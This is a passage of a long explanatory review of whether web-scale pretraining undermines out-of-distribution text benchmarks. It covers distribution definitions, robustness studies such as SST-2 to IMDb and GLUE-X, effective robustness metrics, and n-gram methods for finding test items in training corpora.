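# Whether Web-Scale Pretraining Turns Out-of-Distribution Text Benchmarks into In-Distribution Ones

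## What it means for a text benchmark to be out of distribution

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of its training, it learns to predict text from a very large corpus, mostly collected from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. For general-purpose assistants, everything after pretraining that shapes the model is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning (training on example requests with good answers) and reinforcement learning (which makes high-scoring responses more likely). Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with known correct answers.

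A benchmark score is easiest to interpret when the training data and test items come from the same process and are split at random. Researchers call such a test set in distribution. Deployed systems rarely meet this condition, because customers start writing about new products and hospitals change their forms, so researchers also build tests that deliberately differ from the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the classical definition. Training pairs of an input X and a correct output Y come from a distribution P_tr(X, Y), test pairs come from P_te(X, Y), and the test is out of distribution when the two differ. The survey also cautions that no model can generalise to a test distribution that does not resemble its training distribution at all. Every out-of-distribution test therefore assumes some relation between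 the two distributions, and the result depends on that relation.

Whether a benchmark is out of distribution for a model trained from scratch on one dataset depends only on the training and test distributions. For a pretrained model, it also depends on the distribution of the pretraining data.

### Three distributions and a film review

The older way to test robustness is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu et al., 2020) applied this method to seven datasets. It split the datasets that had metadata, dividing restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product category, and sentence pairs by whether they came from telephone calls, letters or face-to-face conversation. It paired each of the others with a dataset for the same task from another source. Models pretrained on large corpora lost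 much less accuracy than older models did when the test data came from a different category or source.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers in natural language processing test generalisation, sets out the notation that the recipe lacks. With x for the input and y for the correct output, there are three distributions to compare:

- p_pre(x, y), the source of the pretraining data;
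- p_ft(x, y), the source of the fine-tuning data;
- p_test(x, y), the source of the test items.

Each distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) describes which texts appear and p(y | x) describes which answer is right for a given text. A covariate shift changes only p(x), and a label shift changes only p(y | x). The review's example of a label shift is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but a compliment to mascara.

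Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, among other pairs of datasets. Both datasets test whether a model can tell if a reviewer liked a film, but SST-2 contains short judgements by expert reviewers, while IMDb contains full-length reviews by members of the public. The shift is therefore mainly in p(x), because the reviews differ in length, vocabulary and register. The relation between text and label, p(y | x), may also change slightly because the labels were produced differently. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022) explains that human annotators labelled SST-2, while IMDb's labels come from the reviewer's own score out of 10, with 4 or less counted as negative, 7 or more as positive, and scores in between excluded.

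RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, scored 95.6% on SST-2 after fine-tuning there and 92.8% on IMDb. If we consider only p_ft and p_test, the model learned from critics' reviews and generalized well to reviews by the public. But p_test may be much closer to p_pre than to p_ft. IMDb is a public website and amateur film reviews are common on the web, so a corpus of web text may have contained many of them. The two accuracy figures don't show whether it did. Fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on another guarantees only that the test set is shifted relative to the fine-tuning data.

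Most of the 619 experiments in the 2022 taxonomy, drawn from 449 papers, involved a shift between the training (or fine-tuning) data and the test data. Far fewer examined a shift that involved pretraining. A growing share fell into a category called "assumed shift", in which the experimenters claimed to test generalisation without examining how the test data related to what the model had trained on.

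### Out of distribution with respect to which stage

A definition from May 2026 makes the missing information explicit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give each training stage k its own distribution D(k). An input x is out of distribution with respect to stage k if x is unlikely under D(k) in some specified sense. The sense might be a probability below a threshold τ(k), or a position outside an estimate of the region that the stage's data cover. Their stages are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses, post-training on data such as human preferences, and optional fine-tuning for a downstream task. (In the vocabulary above, their instruction stage is part of post-training.)

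The same input can then be in distribution for one stage of training and out of distribution for another. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format. Pretraining covered plenty of such code, but the instruction data contained nothing in that format. If the model fails, it has failed to follow an instruction rather than lacked the knowledge, and the two problems need different fixes. The IMDb review is likewise out of distribution with respect to fine-tuning on SST-2 but in distribution with respect to pretraining, if the guess about the pretraining corpus is right.

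Wang and colleagues also call an input out of distribution for the model as a whole if it is out of distribution for any stage "operationally relevant to the task". Under this definition, IMDb is out of distribution if fine-tuning is the relevant stage but not if pretraining is, and the definition doesn't specify which one to choose. It is still modestly useful here because it requires anyone making a claim about robustness to name the stage, so that people can at least disagree about the same thing.

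Checking such a claim requires data from the stage, so it matters how observable the stage's distribution is. A distribution is fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset are available, and unobservable if there is no sample. Fine-tuning sets like SST-2 are public and fully observable, but most pretraining corpora are not. Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could therefore search all of its post-training data for text related to benchmark items. They searched only a random 1% of its pretraining data, even though all of it was available. Converting that 1%, which came to 260 gigabytes, into a searchable form took about two days on eight high-end processors.

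Outsiders cannot run that kind of search for closed models, because the company keeps the corpus private. They can send the model questions but cannot list what it trained on. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, does not change this, because weights are not a readable copy of the text. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 models whose weights were available. Most of the recent ones had undisclosed pretraining data, and retraining them all on a common corpus would have cost too much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the topics on which companies disclose least. For a typical commercial model, then, only the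 developer could verify that a benchmark is out of distribution with respect to pretraining.

### What a drop in accuracy measures

Suppose a fine-tuned model loses three points on a shifted test set. Yu and colleagues ask what this drop measures. It might reflect the distance between the test data and the fine-tuning data, as intended, or the distance between the test data and the fine-tuning and pretraining data combined. In the second case, a small drop could mean only that the test data was close to data the model had already been trained on.

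Yu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the combined distance matters. In several image-recognition studies, freezing a pretrained network and training only a simple final layer beat fine-tuning the whole network. On a number of tasks, it also beat algorithms designed for generalising across domains. Yu and colleagues infer that the scores depend more on making good use of the pretrained weights than on generalising from the training data to the test data. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the pretrained weights help. The benchmark would be in distribution only if the weights encode the test domain in particular, and they may instead encode features that are useful nearly everywhere.

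Researchers have tried to restore a clean comparison in a few ways, all with drawbacks. One is to drop pretraining and train every model from scratch. The two-distribution definition then applies again, but the training is expensive and nobody would deploy the resulting models. Another is to make new data. The builders of ObjectNet, an image dataset, took new photographs of objects from odd angles and against odd backgrounds, and models trained on an older image collection did far worse on them. Yu and colleagues point out that later crawls may pick up the photographs, which would end this protection.

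A third way is to make the problem small enough for the experimenter to control everything. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories generated by GPT-4, then tests it on stories with typing errors inserted, one per affected word. The researchers did not expect GPT-4's stories to contain typing errors, so the model should have had essentially no exposure to them. This claim of novelty is about as secure as such claims get, but it concerns misspelled words in children's stories, and how far it carries over to a model trained on trillions of words of web text is unknown.

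### Why improbable is not the same as new

Low probability under the pretraining distribution is by itself a poor test of whether an item is new, although the stage-aware definition suggests it, because almost every long text is improbable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes in another context that the probabilities of whole sequences can be "astronomically small". Suppose a model gives each successive token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 1/20 on average, which is good prediction. A 20-token verdict from a critic then has a probability of about 10^−26, and a 200-token review by a member of the public about 10^−260. Both could be ordinary examples of their kind, but any threshold between those two values would label the longer text out of distribution because of its length.

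Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but leaves other problems. Nobody has the true distribution of web text, so a researcher can compute only the trained model's estimate of the probability. A model that has learned well will give high probability to texts it never trained on, so a high average does not show that the model trained on the text. A low average may be due only to bad spelling. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models to be unreliable detectors of out-of-distribution text.

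Zhao describes the pretraining distribution as a weighted mixture of many sources, P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M. In a large corpus, even a domain with a tiny weight can contribute a lot of text. If film reviews made up one part in 100,000 of a trillion-token corpus, a randomly drawn passage would almost never be a film review, but the model would have trained on ten million tokens of them.

So one has to choose in what respect an item is supposed to be new. The taxonomy in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* represents this choice with a variable τ, which stands for a property of the data such as length, date of writing or the presence of a grammatical construction. The experimenter splits the data into training and test sets by the value of τ, so the sets differ in τ but may not differ in other properties.

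Most disputes over whether a text benchmark is out of distribution concern its wording, topic, task or rule. A review written this week of a film released this week has new wording, since no earlier document contains it. Its topic is new if defined as this film, but old if defined as films in general. The task of telling praise from complaint is old, and so is the rule that connects words like "tedious" to the negative label. An instruction to mark a review positive if the writer seems to have watched the film alone uses only common words, and a language model would assign it a fairly high probability, but the model has probably never been trained on that labelling rule. A probability score would therefore rank the review as further out of distribution than the instruction, which is the wrong order for testing whether models can learn unfamiliar rules.

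### Four kinds of exposure

The same levels help distinguish the ways in which pretraining, or any other training stage, could have prepared a model for a benchmark. These ways differ in what the training data contain and, more usefully, in where the resulting advantage should end.

| Kind of exposure | What the training data contain | Film-review example | Where the advantage should run out |
|---|---|---|---|
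| Item exposure (contamination) | The test item itself, as an exact duplicate: word for word, up to formatting | The IMDb review, perhaps with its star rating | On any review that was not in the data |
| Semantic duplicate | A text worded differently, such that learning it suffices to solve the item | A close paraphrase of the review, with a verdict | On items that have no such counterpart |
| Task exposure | The same kind of question, without the benchmark's items | Product reviews paired with "positive" or "negative" | On tasks of a different kind |
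| Domain exposure | Text from the same domain, without the items or the task | Film discussion with no ratings attached | On text from unfamiliar domains |

If exposure to the test items explained a score, the score would measure memory, and accuracy should fall on newly written items. It also matters whether the labels leaked along with the text. IMDb's labels come from the reviewers' own ratings, so a single crawled page could contain both a review and the rating that determines its label. Annotators labelled SST-2's sentences after the reviews were published, so a page with the critic's original sentence would not include its label.

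The definition of a semantic duplicate comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who use it mainly for programming and logic problems. For example, one benchmark item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and they found a differently written function in Olmo 3's training data that does the same thing. Anyone who has learned one can do the other, although the two share hardly any strings. Because a similar subject isn't enough to make a duplicate, they used similarity of content to find candidates and then used a second model to check whether each candidate supplied the solution. If such duplicates explained a score, the model would have learned something real but narrow. The definition fits film reviews less well, because it is hard to say what "solving" one review teaches about another unless the two are near-paraphrases.

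Task exposure differs morally as well as technically. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who call it training on the test task, insist that it is not malpractice. Developers add question-and-answer data to pretraining or choose the mix of web text that does best on benchmarks, and both are reasonable ways to build a useful model. If task exposure explained a score, the skill would still be real and would extend to new questions of the same form. But comparisons between models would be less reliable, because a higher score might only show that one model had trained more on that kind of task.

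Domain exposure is the hardest kind of exposure to object to and to rule out. If it explained a model's score on a benchmark of film reviews, the model would handle new film reviews about as well as those in the benchmark, but the score would be a poor guide to its accuracy on kinds of text absent from its training data. Web text from a domain also often includes examples of the task itself. A review followed by "2/10", for instance, is a labelled example of sentiment classification.

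### A strong claim and a weaker one

The claim that web-scale pretraining has spoiled out-of-distribution benchmarks can mean two things. The stronger version is that the training data contained the test items or their semantic duplicates, and that the scores depend on them. The weaker version is that the training data covered the same domain. The film reviews in a benchmark may all be new to the model, but if it was trained on other film reviews, the benchmark doesn't measure how it performs in an unfamiliar domain. Task exposure falls between the two, because practice at classifying reviews gives a model more than familiarity with their style but doesn't supply the test answers.

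The weaker claim casts less doubt on the score than on what people infer from it. A company that wants to sort amateur film reviews can trust the 92.8% even if the pretraining data was full of such reviews, provided its own reviews resemble the ones in the test. But the same figure is weak evidence that the model would do well on very different text, such as a factory's private maintenance logs. Zhao makes the general point that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals or hidden assumptions change.

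The claims also need different evidence. Removing every copy and paraphrase of the IMDb test set from a corpus would refute the strong claim for that benchmark but not the weaker one, because the corpus would still contain all the other film reviews.

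## The robustness results that need explaining

RoBERTa's small drop in performance between two kinds of film review is one of a set of results, most from 2020 to 2023, that gave pretrained models a reputation for robustness. The models are now several generations old, but any explanation based on pretraining data still has to account for their results, which are less uniform than that reputation suggests.

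### The comparison of 2020

Hendrycks and colleagues compared three kinds of model. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, counts the words in a text and ignores their order. In the second kind, a small network, such as an LSTM, which processes a text word by word, learns the task from word vectors. These are lists of numbers that represent single words and are learned in advance from a large corpus. The third kind is a pretrained Transformer, such as BERT or RoBERTa. Pretraining sets the weights of the whole network, and fine-tuning only adjusts them.

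The widest gap appeared on semantic similarity, where a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning. Its score is the correlation between its ratings and people's, with 100 as a perfect match. After training on image captions, an LSTM scored 75.7 on more image captions but only 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3 on the same two tests. Pretrained models also held up on textual entailment, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, fine-tuned on transcribed telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on telephone text, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation.

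The other results are more mixed. When models were trained on news headlines and tested on sentence pairs from another news dataset, RoBERTa's similarity score fell from 91.3 to 75.5, and that of BERT Large, the bigger of two BERT models, fell from 88.3 to 63.6. BERT also did poorly when it was trained on reviews of baby clothing and tested on reviews of music. On film reviews, BERT Base and a small convolutional network built on word vectors both lost 4.4 points from SST-2 to IMDb, though BERT was more accurate on both datasets. From IMDb to SST-2, BERT lost 4.3 points and the convolutional network lost 8.0.

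Nearly every model handled some of the shifts easily. The same kind of convolutional network, trained on reviews of American restaurants, lost at most one point on Chinese, Italian or Japanese ones, while RoBERTa lost up to 2.2. The entailment shift may also have been easy for older models, since Hendrycks and colleagues give no results for them on those genres. Some changes in score had little to do with unfamiliar text. On a reading-comprehension task built from two news outlets, most models did worse when they moved from CNN to the Daily Mail but better when they moved the other way, probably because the CNN questions were easier. A drop between two test sets always combines the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty.

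### Harder test sets

GLUE is a collection of language tasks that was once the standard test for models like BERT. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept GLUE's training sets and added 15 out-of-distribution test sets covering eight of its tasks. The scores of 21 pretrained models fell on average by about 20% of their original value. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. People did the same tasks after seeing a few examples from the original datasets, and their score fell from 87.1 to about 80.

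Results varied widely between tasks, even though the average looks like evidence against robustness. After fine-tuning on SST-2, ELECTRA-large averaged 94.7% on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the shopping site Flipkart, compared with 92.4% for people. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, it scored 37.9 on a correlation scale, compared with 59.0 for people. The model did best relative to people on the task whose test sets all came from large public review sites.

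Results on the other tasks don't fit neatly with the idea that models are robust wherever the web is full of the test text. The shifted tests for one of the paraphrase tasks used questions from Quora and posts from Twitter, which are also public web text, and the best model scored 72.7 there against 79.3 for people. Sentiment classification may just be easier, with cues like "terrible" that keep their meaning from site to site.

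Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, thought that earlier shifts had been too mild, and SST-2 and IMDb were their leading example. They used a sentence-encoding model to turn every text into a vector, averaged the vectors within each dataset, and measured the cosine similarity between the averages. The two film-review datasets scored 84.6 out of 100, one of the highest values among the sentiment datasets they considered. They also fine-tuned a model called T5-large on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on held-out Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb. (IMDb has two labels where Amazon has three, which makes it easier, but the move from products to films evidently cost very little.)

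Their own benchmark, BOSS, has one large training set and three shifted test sets for each of five tasks. They looked for test sets that came from distinct sources and had low similarity to the training set, and favored those that caused the largest drops in performance. For sentiment, they chose tweets, DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model, and SST. The Amazon-trained model scored 49.9% on the tweets, 47.4% on DynaSent, and 75.2% on SST.

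Choosing test sets by the size of the drop guarantees that they are hard, but not that they are unfamiliar. By the team's similarity measure, DynaSent is closer to the Amazon reviews (57.3) than IMDb is (36.7), yet the model's accuracy was 45 points lower on DynaSent. Much of the difficulty presumably comes from how people chose and wrote the sentences. Most of the text in BOSS also comes from ordinary web sources, including Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit, CNN and Rotten Tomatoes. The exceptions are contracts and other legal text, and two datasets that GPT-3 generated.

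BOSS also produced an early result for general-purpose models. With only an instruction and no fine-tuning, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 85.6% on Amazon reviews, below the fine-tuned T5-large, but 74.5% on DynaSent and 68.3% on tweets, about 27 and 18 points above T5-large. Yuan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which datasets were out of distribution for such models, and that contamination could have inflated the scores. They regarded only a temporal shift as confirmed, on data released after the training cutoff.

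### Robustness without fine-tuning

A large model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. This allows a different kind of shift, between the examples in the prompt and the test item. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) took 16 examples per label from one film-review dataset and tested the model on another. They replaced "positive" and "negative" with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the model had to work out the task from the examples.

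The second-smallest of four InstructGPT models scored 91% when the examples and test items both came from the SST-2 dataset, but 63% when the test items came from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset instead. The largest model scored 93% in both cases. Wei and colleagues concluded that robustness to shifted datasets emerges with scale.

Each score rests on 100 test items, which is enough to establish a difference of 28 points. But SST's sentences also come from the Rotten Tomatoes website, as the BOSS study records, so the two datasets contain the same kind of text, and the smaller model's sharp drop is hard to attribute to an unfamiliar domain. More likely, the model had learned the meaning of "foo" unreliably, and small differences between the datasets were enough to lower its score. The result is informative about learning from examples, but it is not evidence of robustness to new domains.

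OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, which made it harder to avoid the question of whether a benchmark was new to the model. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the version of 13 February 2023 without fine-tuning or examples. ChatGPT was more robust than every other model tested to deliberate typing errors, distracting additions and similar traps, although such changes still made it fail on about 40% of the film-review items. To test out-of-distribution text, the researchers picked two datasets released in 2022, because they believed that ChatGPT's data ran to 2021 and worried that it might include older benchmarks.

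The first was a set of product reviews from Flipkart, of which they used the 331 that were 150 to 160 characters long. The second was DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records for automatic diagnosis. They sampled 100 records and translated them from French. Each record became a short account of a patient's age, sex and first symptom, followed by questions and answers, and the model had to choose the most likely of 50 diseases.

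| Model | Flipkart reviews (F1) | DDXPlus diagnosis (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| DeBERTa-L (435 million parameters) | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 60.6 | 20.2 |

F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. ChatGPT had the top score on both datasets, but it tied with a far smaller model on Flipkart, and its lead over text-davinci-003 on DDXPlus was less than one patient in a hundred. The low diagnosis scores don't show that the domain was new, because choosing among 50 diseases from a short interview is hard even for a model trained on plenty of medical text.

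The researchers themselves suggested thinking of the two datasets as "out-of-example", meaning that the particular items had not been in ChatGPT's training data. In their discussion they added that product reviews and medical diagnosis are common domains on the internet, so the tests may not be out of distribution for these models, and they asked for new datasets from rarer domains. They still thought the later release date made the tests useful. That argument works better for DDXPlus than for Flipkart, because Flipkart's reviews may have been online for years before the dataset was released in 2022.

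Others who reused the datasets were not always as cautious. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, used Flipkart and DDXPlus to test two Llama 2 models and Mixtral. They describe Flipkart's domain as probably underrepresented in training data, then state without evidence that they assume both datasets are out of distribution. The three models came out in 2023, after both datasets were public, so the argument from release dates had also become weaker. Their main question was whether robustness to adversarial inputs correlates with robustness to shifted ones, and the answer depends on the datasets being out of distribution.

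None of these studies measured how often its sources occur in a pretraining corpus, so the last column below is a judgement based on how public each source is.

| Shifted test text | Study | Likely presence on the open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon | Hendrycks and colleagues; Yang and colleagues (GLUE-X) | Very common |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | Hendrycks and colleagues | Very common |
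| Letters and transcribed conversation | Hendrycks and colleagues | Less common |
| Tweets | Yuan and colleagues | Common |
| Sentences written to defeat a model | Yuan and colleagues | Rare as sentences, common in subject |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Wei and colleagues | Very common |
| Flipkart reviews | Wang and colleagues (ChatGPT) | Common |
| Synthetic patient interviews | Wang and colleagues (ChatGPT) | Rare in format, common in subject |

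### Effective robustness

So far, robustness has meant either a small drop or a high score on the shifted test, but these two measures can rank models differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted test, mainly because it started higher, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

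Their remedy was effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on the shifted test beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

Here f is the model, and β is a curve fitted to a set of baseline models with no special claim to robustness. It takes an accuracy on the ordinary test and returns the expected accuracy on the shifted one. The usual form is

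β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

and expit is the inverse of logit. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and on many pairs of test sets the baseline models then fall close to a straight line with slope w and intercept b. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

The film-review scores from 2020 give a rough example in text. Fitting the line to the SST-2 and IMDb scores of the seven models that are not pretrained Transformers gives w = 0.671 and b = 0.163. RoBERTa scored 95.6% on SST-2, a logit of 3.08, from which the line predicts a logit of 2.23 on IMDb, or 90.3%. RoBERTa actually scored 92.8%, so its effective robustness is about 2.5 points. For BERT Large, the same calculation gives 0.6 points. These figures are shaky because one of the seven baseline models sits 3.3 points below the line and RoBERTa's SST-2 score lies far outside the baselines' range.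 Still, RoBERTa's higher SST-2 score predicts most of its 10-point lead on IMDb over the best LSTM or convolutional network.

The pattern is clearer in larger collections of models. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image classifiers and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though that did not always work. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated over 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets. In many cases, a model's accuracy on in-distribution data alone determined its accuracy on shifted data. But models that worked from an instruction or from examples in the prompt were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones.

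### The choice of ordinary test set

The formula needs an ordinary test set, and the choice is obvious for a model trained on one dataset but much less so for a model whose training data came from somewhere else. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that this choice can reverse the result.

One study compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The shifted test was ImageNet-V2, a later replication of the ImageNet test set. When ImageNet was the ordinary test, the YFCC models looked more robust because most of them scored higher on ImageNet-V2 than the trend among ImageNet models predicted from their ordinary-test accuracy. When the study used held-out YFCC images as the ordinary test,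 keeping the same models and shifted test, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust.

A model does relatively badly on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low score on the shifted test too. The model then scores higher than predicted and looks robust, partly because its score on the ordinary test was low.

Shi and colleagues' correction is to use one ordinary test for each training distribution. With accuracies x and y on two such tests, the prediction becomes

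β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

and effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus the prediction. The line has become a plane. To fit it, they trained models on different amounts of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. For the captioned collections, which have no class labels, they made the test sets by matching captions to ImageNet's class names.

Averaged over four shifted tests, the apparent advantage of models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, fell from 5.96 points to about zero, and that of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77. Any second predictor improves a fit somewhat, but this one improved it far more than that. On one of the tests, ImageNet-R, the share of variation explained rose from 22% to 98%. The plane also worked fairly well for models that weren't used to fit it. For downloaded LAION models, the average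 prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6, though on ImageNet-R they still did 7.5 points better than predicted.

A corrected value of zero means that the LAION models' accuracy on the shifted tests is about what one would expect from their accuracy on both kinds of training data, so there is no further robustness to explain. The correction doesn't change the models' accuracy.

Shi and colleagues experimented only on images and left language for future work, but gpt-3.5-turbo's results on BOSS show the same pattern. The model scored below T5-large on Amazon reviews and far above it on tweets, so it would look extremely robust if Amazon were the only reference. T5-large was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, but nothing suggests that they had a comparable place in gpt-3.5-turbo's training. The question-answering models that worked from prompts alone could also owe part of their advantage to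 the reference test, though how much is unknown. Correcting for this would require a test set drawn from each model's training distribution, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be done for models with private data. They also point out that a shifted test may be less out of distribution for a model with very large pretraining data, a problem that no choice of reference fixes.

### More data is not a sufficient explanation

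Hendrycks and colleagues noticed a problem with the simplest explanation of these results, that pretrained models had trained on more text. The GloVe word vectors used by several of the weaker models came from roughly 840 billion tokens, about 280 times as many as the roughly 3 billion in BERT's pretraining corpus. Yet the LSTM with GloVe vectors lost 36.7 points in the move from image captions to video captions, while BERT Base lost 2.3.

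This rules out the amount of text as the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, because a model can be exposed to a lot of text from a domain and be unable to retain most of it. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence, so it passes on little of what its corpus contained about how words combine. The small network on top has to learn that from the fine-tuning data. BERT's pretraining also trained the layers that combine words.

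BERT poses another problem for the exposure account. Its developers pretrained it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, where amateur film reviews are presumably scarce, yet it reached 87.5% on IMDb after fine-tuning on critics' sentences. Exposure to the domain is therefore unlikely to account for most of BERT's score, though it may have helped RoBERTa, whose corpus was larger and more varied, do better.

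A better test of the effect of pretraining data size holds the type of model fixed. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned each on subsets of different sizes. They then interpolated between the results to compare models at equal ordinary accuracy. More pretraining text improved average effective robustness on sentiment and entailment. It made no significant difference on average on question answering, although it helped on one set of biomedical questions.

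Increasing model size also had mixed effects. Larger BERT models were more robust on sentiment on average, but they had lower effective robustness on the best-known film-review shift, from SST-2 to IMDb, because they improved on SST-2 and not on IMDb. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater length of the IMDb reviews. If they are right, the main obstacle in that shift was length rather than subject matter.

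The result for pretraining data is compatible with domain exposure, because a larger sample of web text contains more reviews. It also contains more of every other kind of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more reviews from the effect of more data in general.

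## Finding test items in the training data

Searching can settle only the first part of the strong claim, that the training data contained the test items. The methods depend on whether the corpus is public.

### How test items get in

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched 46 terabytes of web text for items from 24 benchmarks and examined the documents that matched. Some were the pages from which the benchmark's makers had taken the items, as with AIME-2024 (competition mathematics problems), SWE-bench (programming tasks drawn from public code repositories) and probably IMDb's reviews. Others were quizzes and later benchmarks that had borrowed items, or papers and blogs that printed an item as an example. Some questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, also circulate online independently of the benchmark.

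Datasets that developers deliberately add to the training data can contain test items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, identifies two such sources: public datasets that include test splits, and synthetic data built from benchmark problems. Test items can also enter during post-training. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* that OpenAI trains on user conversations, which could include versions of test items, for instance when a researcher has pasted them into the chatbot.

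Blocking a benchmark's source pages does little to keep its questions out of training data. MMLU's makers published a list of web addresses for developers to exclude. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that excluding those addresses would have prevented only 1.5% of the leaks they detected. Excluding every site on the list would have prevented only 21%, because the questions had spread elsewhere.

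### Leaked questions and leaked answers

Some leaked questions appear with their answers and others without. Li and colleagues found 29.1% of MMLU's test questions online, 24.3% with the correct answer on the same page and 4.8% without it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort their matches. In a web crawl from January 2025, 58% of the matching items appeared with the answer in the benchmark's own format, another 6% with the answer in ordinary prose, and about 30% without the answer. In one of the prose matches, the item asks which animal a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, and an academic paper contained the same sentence completed with "a gecko".

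If a test item's text leaked without its label, the effect of training on that item is hard to distinguish from the effect of training on similar text. For example, if a crawler collected an IMDb review without its star rating, the model learns from it as it would from any other film review.

### Matching word sequences

With an open corpus, the usual method is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The developers of GPT-3 flagged any test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Xu and colleagues used a graded version. They took every 50-character stretch of an item that begins at the start of a word, and computed

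η = (stretches that occur somewhere in the corpus) / (all stretches in the item)

They called an item clean if η was below 20%, dirty if it was 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

The invented review "The second half drags badly, but the ending in the lighthouse almost makes up for it" contains seven overlapping ten-word stretches, the first running from "The second" to "in the". If a web page contains the sentence word for word, all seven match and η, the matching share, is 100%. If the page has "Its" instead of "The" at the start, only the first stretch fails, so η is 86% and the item still counts as dirty. If it has "finale" instead of "ending", all seven fail because each includes that word, and the item counts as clean even though a reader would recognise the copy. This error is much less likely with a 200-word review, where changing one word affects at most ten of the 191 stretches.

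Matching also produces false alarms, particularly for short items. The question "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a commonsense benchmark, matched a page of unrelated dialogue. Requiring longer runs of matching words reduces the problem. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems drawn from research papers, roughly measured this effect by searching an older corpus for problems whose source papers appeared in April 2023 or later, too late for the corpus to contain them. With runs of 8 words, 64.5% of these problems matched, compared with 3.1% for runs of 13 words.

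A long passage can appear in both a benchmark and the training data without being a leaked test item. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, reports finding Quranic verses and standard instruction wording in both its benchmarks and thousands of training documents. One such passage matched 11,485 documents. The developers reviewed these matches and excluded them before removing anything. *K2-Horizon* gives rare word sequences more weight than common ones and requires closer matches for short items. The paper acknowledges that its scan cannot find paraphrased or translated items, which is a serious gap.

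### Searching a whole corpus

Comparing each test item with every document would take too long, so researchers build an index first. One kind, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last, without reading the whole corpus.

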